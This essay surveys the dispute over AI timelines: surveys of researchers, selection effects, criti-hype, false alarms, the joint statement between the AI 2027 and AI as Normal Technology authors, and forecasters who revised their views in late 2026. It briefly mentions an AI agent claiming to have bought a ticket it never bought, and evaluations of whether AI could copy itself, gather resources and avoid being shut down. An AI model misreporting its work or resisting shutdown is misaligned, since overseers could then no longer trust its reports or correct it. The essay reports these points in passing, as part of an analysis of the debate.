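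Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. As evidence of fire it is actually weaker than smoke, since most alarms are false. Nobody has to look foolish by being the first to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks AI will never provide such a moment, since people will always be able to argue about what the latest result means. (One reader replied that he got the same uncertain feeling from fire alarms, and therefore normally ignored them.)

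Yudkowsky also thinks experts were saying what their colleagues expected to hear. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when all occupations would be automated gave a median of 121 years, while those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 44. A reader suggested a more ordinary explanation. The researchers asked about occupations had just given dates for several particular jobs, and may have wanted their date for "all occupations" to be later than each of those.

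Two surveys come close to testing for pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers, though they asked about AI consciousness rather than rapid change. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts guessed their own group's median forecast about the timing of digital minds, meaning computers with subjective experience. AI researchers and policy experts guessed 32 percent on average, but the true figure was 50 percent. As Yudkowsky would predict, they took the idea more seriously than they thought their colleagues did. Experts in philosophy and other sciences were almost exactly right about their own group.

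*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 percent that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034. On average, they guessed that their peers' median was 44 percent, so they overestimated their colleagues' confidence. They underestimated it when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, guessing 2074 on average when the true median was 2050. Researchers are evidently poor judges of what their colleagues think, but these results don't show that they consistently mistake private worry for calm.

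The smoke experiment is also an imperfect model of the dispute. The actors' calm was no evidence about the danger, because they were following a script. Many engineers who stay calm about AI have used it every day for a year and thought about it, so their calm is some evidence about AI. Alarm can also spread in the same way as calm, because someone who privately thinks the fear is excessive may keep quiet in a group where most people look frightened.

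The mathematical results of 2026 roughly tested the claim that people would never agree on a warning sign in advance. Yudkowsky himself called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named beforehand as a warning. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November, but much of mathematicians' discussion was about whether anyone understood the proof. That fits his view that people can argue about any sign, though many of the mathematicians had good reasons to discuss something other than the warning.

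### Jobs and professional identity

Advocates often suspect that programmers doubt AI because they earn their living from a skill it might replace. Many programmers also enjoy that skill and are proud of it. The suspicion is reasonable, since almost half the developers in JetBrains' survey felt less ownership of their code. But JetBrains didn't ask whether those developers also expected slower progress, so the survey can't show whether the two are related.

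METR's 2025 trial counts somewhat against this explanation. Programmers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but they should have underestimated it if their judgement were mainly a defence of their own value. Fear for a job doesn't always lead to doubt, either. An illustrator who has already lost clients to AI might readily believe the advocates' predictions. And if professional pride distorts judgement, it should also affect people at AI companies, who would like to think they are doing the most important work in history.

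### Groups that agree with themselves

Suppose 10,000 people read the argument for imminent superintelligence, 3 percent find it convincing, and those 300 go to work on AI safety. A newcomer to the field meets 300 intelligent people who have studied the question and nearly all agree. The newcomer doesn't meet the 9,700 who were unconvinced, because they went back to their jobs. The agreement inside the field is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

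People who share the advocates' worries acknowledge something similar. Trippenbach and colleagues write that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to think about mortal danger and remain effective, and that the warnings that moved them might not move most other people. *Futures with Digital Minds* says its survey may have attracted people who expected digital minds soon. Most of Epoch AI's volunteer forecasters found its survey through X or an AI newsletter, and most were advocates.

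Selection affects both sides, since someone who finds the sceptics convincing is unlikely to join an AI safety group but quite likely to subscribe to Marcus's newsletter. Selection also can't easily explain why people change their minds. Karpathy came round to coding agents after years in the field, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later before moving them earlier again. A group that only confirmed its members' beliefs would not have produced these changes. Still, anyone who counts experts should ask how those experts were selected. Employees of AI companies are a particularly awkward case, because they joined partly for their beliefs but have also seen models that nobody else has.

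A harsher version of this explanation is that belief in rapid AI progress is a religion. Fisher and Severini trace much of the advocates' thinking to the Singularitarians, a movement of the 1980s and 1990s that expected technological progress to become almost infinitely fast. Ray Kurzweil, its best-known member, argues that a law of accelerating returns has operated since the Big Bang. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." These origins don't discredit a forecast based on METR's measurements, just as Newton's interest in alchemy doesn't discredit his laws of motion.

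### Expectations that attract money

The sociologists Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argued in a 2006 review, "The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology", that expectations influence the future as well as describe it. A bold forecast gives investors a reason to fund a technology and researchers a reason to work on it, and once enough of them have done so, competitors feel they have to follow. Technologies with modest forecasts may never get the chance to prove their worth, so advocates always have an incentive to promise a lot. Disappointment often follows, as it did in the AI winters.

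Moore's law, for example, began in 1965 as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chip makers later planned their work around it because each expected its rivals to keep up, and their planning helped keep the trend going.

Fisher and Severini see a similar effect in AI, where the belief that the technology will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, included such a race in his 1993 forecast, arguing that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first because they had so much to gain.

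This criticism of advocates is weaker than it sounds. If expectations attract the money that pays for the chips that produce better models, then the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, and a sceptic who says that AI is advancing only because people believe in it has conceded that it is advancing. The theory gives better grounds for doubting transformation, because investors can pay for data centres in the hope of future demand but can't make a hospital reorganise itself. The theory is also little help in predicting which expectations will succeed, because the same process attracts money to technologies whether or not they work.

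### Critics who spread the promoters' claims

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's most extravagant claims but presents them as threats rather than promises. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control its users' minds repeats what the app's advertising department wants customers to believe. Bender makes a similar complaint about predictions of AI doom.

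In March 2026, Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that AI safety advocates who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by insisting that language models were about to change the world. He said they gave AI companies free publicity, made them richer, and helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation. He linked this to Amodei's refusal to let the American military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suggested that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

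Much of the argument depends on that "perhaps". Marcus offers no evidence of what Hegseth had read or believed, and the Pentagon had plenty of other reasons to want the best available software. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users probably influenced investors more than any warning about extinction did. The warnings quite plausibly helped, but nobody has measured how much.

Later events have also undercut part of Marcus's case. He included a passage from the summer of 2025 in which he saw no evidence that language models could outdo human scientists at anything but menial work. Within months of his essay, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He also quoted the writer Casey Mock, who called the advocates' predictions wrong "nearly without exception". Their record on AI capabilities since 2022 doesn't support that claim. But the charge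 of spreading hype doesn't depend on the hype being false. If AI is as dangerous as the advocates say, publicity that drew more money and more governments into the race did even greater harm.

Marcus's essay also claims that melodrama about the future draws attention away from present problems such as cybercrime and deepfakes, and researchers have tested this claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms such as bias, or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

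The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which most participants still considered more likely. In one experiment, the headlines seemed to make immediate harms look less serious, but a later, larger experiment did not replicate this. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract ordinary readers from immediate harms, at least after a single set. The experiments could not measure whether legislators, journalists or charities have spent less time and money on present harms, which is closer to what the critics usually mean.

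### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Marcus also worries that after premature warnings, nobody will listen when human-level AI does arrive. Studies of weather warnings partly support this fear. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But in a 1998 study, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the South Carolina coast and found that an unnecessary evacuation for one hurricane had little influence on whether people left for another in the same season.

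The difference may arise because people can follow a hurricane on a map for days and see why it missed them, so they may still regard the warning as sensible. Tornado warnings come only minutes ahead, often with no visible sign of danger. In laboratory experiments on weather decisions, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc also found that people made better use of forecasts that stated the probability of bad weather.

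If this carries over to AI, a forecaster who says there is a 20 percent chance of upheaval by 2027 should lose less trust in 2028 than one who says it is coming. But readers have to notice the number, which many newspapers failed to do with *AI 2027*. The comparison with tornado warnings is also loose. They expire within the hour and everyone can see whether a tornado came, while an AI forecast may run for years and people may still disagree about whether it came true.

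### Messages about AI timelines

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when AI is predicted to replace workers sooner. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment, which divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth received no date. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about losing jobs, or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Together, the three messages made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but did not change the policies they wanted.

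Oddly, the most distant date seemed to have the largest effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 message significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because participants found it more credible. This could also be chance, since with about 600 people in each group, three messages with similar effects can easily differ in whether they reach statistical significance. The experiment took place in March 2024, and people who weren't worried by the 2026 date have so far been right.

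Campaigners have looked for messages that work better. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. *AI message testing August 2026*, by the market research firm Engagious, found that people supported six proposed safeguards, including an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So advocates may not need to persuade people about timelines to gain their support for regulation.

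All of these experiments tested the general public, and none reported separate results for programmers, mathematicians or AI researchers. Technical readers might well respond differently, because they are more likely to ask what a date is based on. Menon and Zhang say their experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. A useful test for engineers would keep the forecast date the same and vary the evidence: one group would see only an expert's opinion, another would see METR's chart, and a third could try the model on their own code.

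## Why the two sides misunderstand each other, and what joint work achieved

People can argue about AI honestly, without bias or a financial interest, and still misunderstand each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this has happened between them and the *AI 2027* team. Several projects have tried to bring such opponents together. They changed few minds but clarified what the two sides disagree about.

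### Two worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that each side holds a worldview, a set of assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence that support one another. To people inside a worldview, its main claims seem almost too obvious to state, so two groups can hold contradictory views and each regard its own as common sense. Anyone who interprets a single claim from one worldview in terms of the other is likely to think its author clueless.

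One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples involves Scott Alexander, who wrote the *AI 2027* team's reply to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Alexander was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. For him it is a *crux*, a point on which much of the rest of his view depends. If AI can improve itself, he expects it to become capable enough to overcome any obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They said little about self-improvement because they thought it would make little difference, but Alexander saw the omission as a serious gap.

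The two sides also disagree about whether to write dated scenarios. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will be much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a concrete answer a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only within the *AI 2027* team's worldview. They think the choices of people and institutions could lead to radically different futures, including one like *AI 2027*, so they give specifics only where they think they can.

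Sometimes the two sides misunderstand each other because they read a single phrase differently. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor used "human ability" to mean what people can do with data, training and computers, including AI. They wondered whether Alexander thought they meant the abilities of early humans.

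This account explains a good deal, but people could also use it as an excuse to avoid testing their views. It is reasonable to decline to describe 2045 in detail, but less reasonable to decline to make any dated prediction, because then nobody could find out who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor do make some dated predictions, for example that humans will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years.

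They have also found that moderated conversations work better than written rebuttals. By September 2025 they had held eight to ten with people who disagreed with them. An editor goes over each conversation before publication, so both sides feel freer to ask stupid questions.

### Two studies of the disagreement

Fisher and Severini see the dispute mainly as a disagreement about history. They compared writings by prominent advocates and sceptics, and divided each side by how confidently its members predict the distant future. Ray Kurzweil considers superhuman intelligence inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers it likely if current trends continue and the technology proves possible. Among the sceptics, the forecaster Theodore Modis makes long-range predictions but expects growth to level off. The economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

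Fisher and Severini find three questions underlying these positions: whether a machine can be intelligent and people could recognise that it was, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether new ideas will outpace the obstacles to progress. They argue that science can't prove an answer to any of them, and want philosophers and historians to have more say in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team over scenarios because they answer the second question differently.

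They also show that sceptics' favourite curves can mislead as badly as advocates' do. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States it is now about 92 percent. (Modis had warned that the prediction was only notional.)

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent advocates and sceptics have appeared. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks, along with the guests' reasons for them, and labelled every supporting claim as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the claims that clashed.

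The table compares each type of claim's share of the arguments with its share of the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally often about every type, one that made up 30 percent of the arguments would also make up about 30 percent of the disagreements.

| Type of claim | Existential risk: share of claims | Existential risk: share of disagreements | Jobs: share of claims | Jobs: share of disagreements |
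|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests disagreed a great deal about what would happen and why, but rarely about facts or values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually and people will develop countermeasures, as they did with spam filters. Yampolskiy thinks nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster, and compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Much of their dispute is about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Values mattered more in another debate, about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

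The method has two weaknesses. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one claim that the models had to supply because the guest never stated it, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Podcast guests also have little time to argue over data, whereas in writing the two sides constantly argue about facts, including what METR's chart measures and how much finished software coding agents produce. Narayanan and Kapoor find it remarkable how widely people differ even about things they can observe, such as how fast AI is spreading.

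The two papers also differ on whether evidence can help. Fisher and Severini think people may never fully answer the underlying questions. Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful, because people can revise forecasts as events unfold and test claims about causes. The jobs debate suggests that both are partly right. The most common optimistic argument, which 17 guests made, was that automating routine work moves people into higher-level work. Some pessimists replied that AI automates thinking itself, so the pattern will not repeat. Employment figures should eventually settle this, but until then people have to decide which past technologies AI resembles.

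### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested persuasion as well as accuracy. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, and then in mixed teams. They argued for four months, exchanged millions of words and could win money for persuading one another, but neither group moved the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

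The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive project (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It brought together 22 people, some of them experts in the field who were very worried about AI and the rest unworried participants, most of whom were superforecasters. The institute asked them to find the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. Again, neither group changed its views much. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the unworried group's was 0.12 percent.

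One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Someone moving from 0.12 percent to 20 percent would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried group was right as if it was wrong. A few years of events were unlikely to provide that, because the two groups had fairly similar expectations for those years.

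The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The unworried group gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

### The joint statement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop on the same problem. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised to find almost none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what both sides believed, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised it until they could all sign it. Asterisk published it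 that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The statement defines *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that if companies built and deployed it within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They thought this unlikely because they believe that nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory alone, and that it would have to develop through long use in the real world, which would limit its pace.

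They agreed on several expectations for the rest of the decade:

- AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- It might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. It might get lost on the airline's website, fail to buy a ticket and then claim to have bought one.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the world would still look basically the same early that year.
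- People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

The signatories also agreed on a good deal of policy. They wanted independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, better protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies were doing. They opposed giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only *AI 2027* describes one as likely.

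### How the statement has held up

The expectation about science began to look wrong within a year. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and hundreds of other results followed in October, mostly from single prompts. These results show that AI can make important discoveries in mathematics with very little help. Both sides had expected this to take longer, which shows that agreement between opponents doesn't make a prediction reliable.

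A defender of the statement could reply that people still choose the problems and sometimes, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the approach. Experimental science is also harder to automate than mathematics. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and notes that physicists ultimately need experiments to choose between theories. The expectation has therefore failed for mathematics but could still hold for laboratory science, and the period it covers has more than two years left.

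The agreement about strong AGI has also broken down. When the statement came out, the *AI 2027* team accepted "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, all later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company with a more conservative view, notes that the team moved towards its position during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back early in 2026. The statement therefore came out when the team's views were unusually close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI that could do all white-collar work was about as likely as not to arrive before 2028.

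A word like "probably" can hide a large disagreement. Two people can both sign a statement that strong AGI probably won't arrive by a certain date, even if one thinks the chance is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 45 percent. The first would need very strong evidence to change their answer, while the second would need very little. Publishing each signatory's probability for every point would have shown how fragile the agreement was.

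Both sides also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but "not dramatically", because the remaining parts would hold it back. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which roughly meets the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. By that standard the expectation was wrong for at least one company, though a doubling is much less than *AI 2027* predicts from full automation.

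A reader who commented on the statement had anticipated the difficulty, asking whether AI would still be a normal technology if it automated 60 or 70 percent of the tasks in AI research but people still supplied the important ideas. The answer isn't clear from the statement, and Anthropic may be moving towards that situation.

The predictions about benchmarks and everyday jobs have been more accurate. Models do very well on benchmarks, yet even the best fell short of an employee's standard when Epoch AI gave them real work. Both sides predicted this combination, but it is too early to settle the question of the flight to Paris.

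On policy, the METR assessment was a partial success. Independent researchers got inside a leading company, as all the signatories wanted, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has since offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But auditing laws are developing slowly, and for now each company decides whom to let in. The signatories also wanted such information to reach the public quickly, which has not happened.

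### Who changed their mind in November 2026

Months of organised debate had changed few people's minds, but events in the autumn of 2026 changed many within weeks. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

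Patel's main reason is mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of proofs only partly satisfies them. AI companies mostly want methods that make models better or cheaper to train, and they can use a method without knowing why it works.

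He adds that useful ideas may exist for years before anyone combines them. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier. An extremely persistent machine with wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might find many such combinations.

The comparison is good but incomplete. A computer can check a finished proof fairly easily, but AI researchers test an idea by training a model, which takes chips and time. A method that helps a small model also may not help a large one. When Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training method, they did badly. Patel also mentions that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of AI a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. That shows how much the researchers value the agents, but not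 how much they have discovered with them.

A reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described asked him whether he had "a real job". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that he had spent a year and a half arguing that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. His essay was about how AI research might produce better models, while the reader was describing how current models perform in an ordinary job. They could both be right, and their exchange is a small example of the misunderstanding that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

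Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe, also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). This matters because Todd found that superforecasters had recently underestimated AI progress more than other experts had. But Sentinel, Patel and the AI Futures Project had already expected superhuman AI within roughly a decade, not half a century, before they shortened their estimates from several years to a few.

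### Who didn't

METR's report persuaded far fewer of the people who had doubted an intelligence explosion altogether. According to Mother Jones, one of them wrote that the report "is missing too much". *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises four reasons Ramez Naam had given in September for thinking that an explosion was not imminent. One was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's estimate undermines that reason but not the other three, which include that each further gain in speed will need far more chips and money.

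In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to most other work. He thinks intelligence may consist mainly of many particular skills rather than a few general tricks for learning. If so, companies would have to develop AI for each kind of work separately. Hanson was debating this with Eliezer Yudkowsky long before ChatGPT, and neither the mathematical results nor METR's report has changed his mind.

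Hanson also argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, the total amount employers pay them should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because total pay would rise only if cheaper software created enough extra demand. If companies wanted only slightly more software, they could hire fewer programmers. His argument about particular skills is stronger, because AI still performs far better in some kinds of work than in others.

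Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is closer to the advocates but expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself enormously within three years without needing many more chips or much more data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil accepts that better AI can help with AI research, but thinks the evidence is too weak to show that this would continue through many rounds of improvement.

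Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but someone who thinks full automation is probably 14 years away can still consider the next three years dangerous.

Patel had expected a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he anticipated. To move from 20 percent to 50 percent, Erdil would need evidence only four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. To reach the worried group's estimate, the unworried forecasters in the 2024 project would have needed evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried group was right as if it was wrong. The people and the questions were different, so the figures don't show that the two camps have converged. Erdil and Kokotajlo could plausibly agree, though, after a year or two of new results.

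They also agreed that even a 20 percent chance justifies serious planning, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
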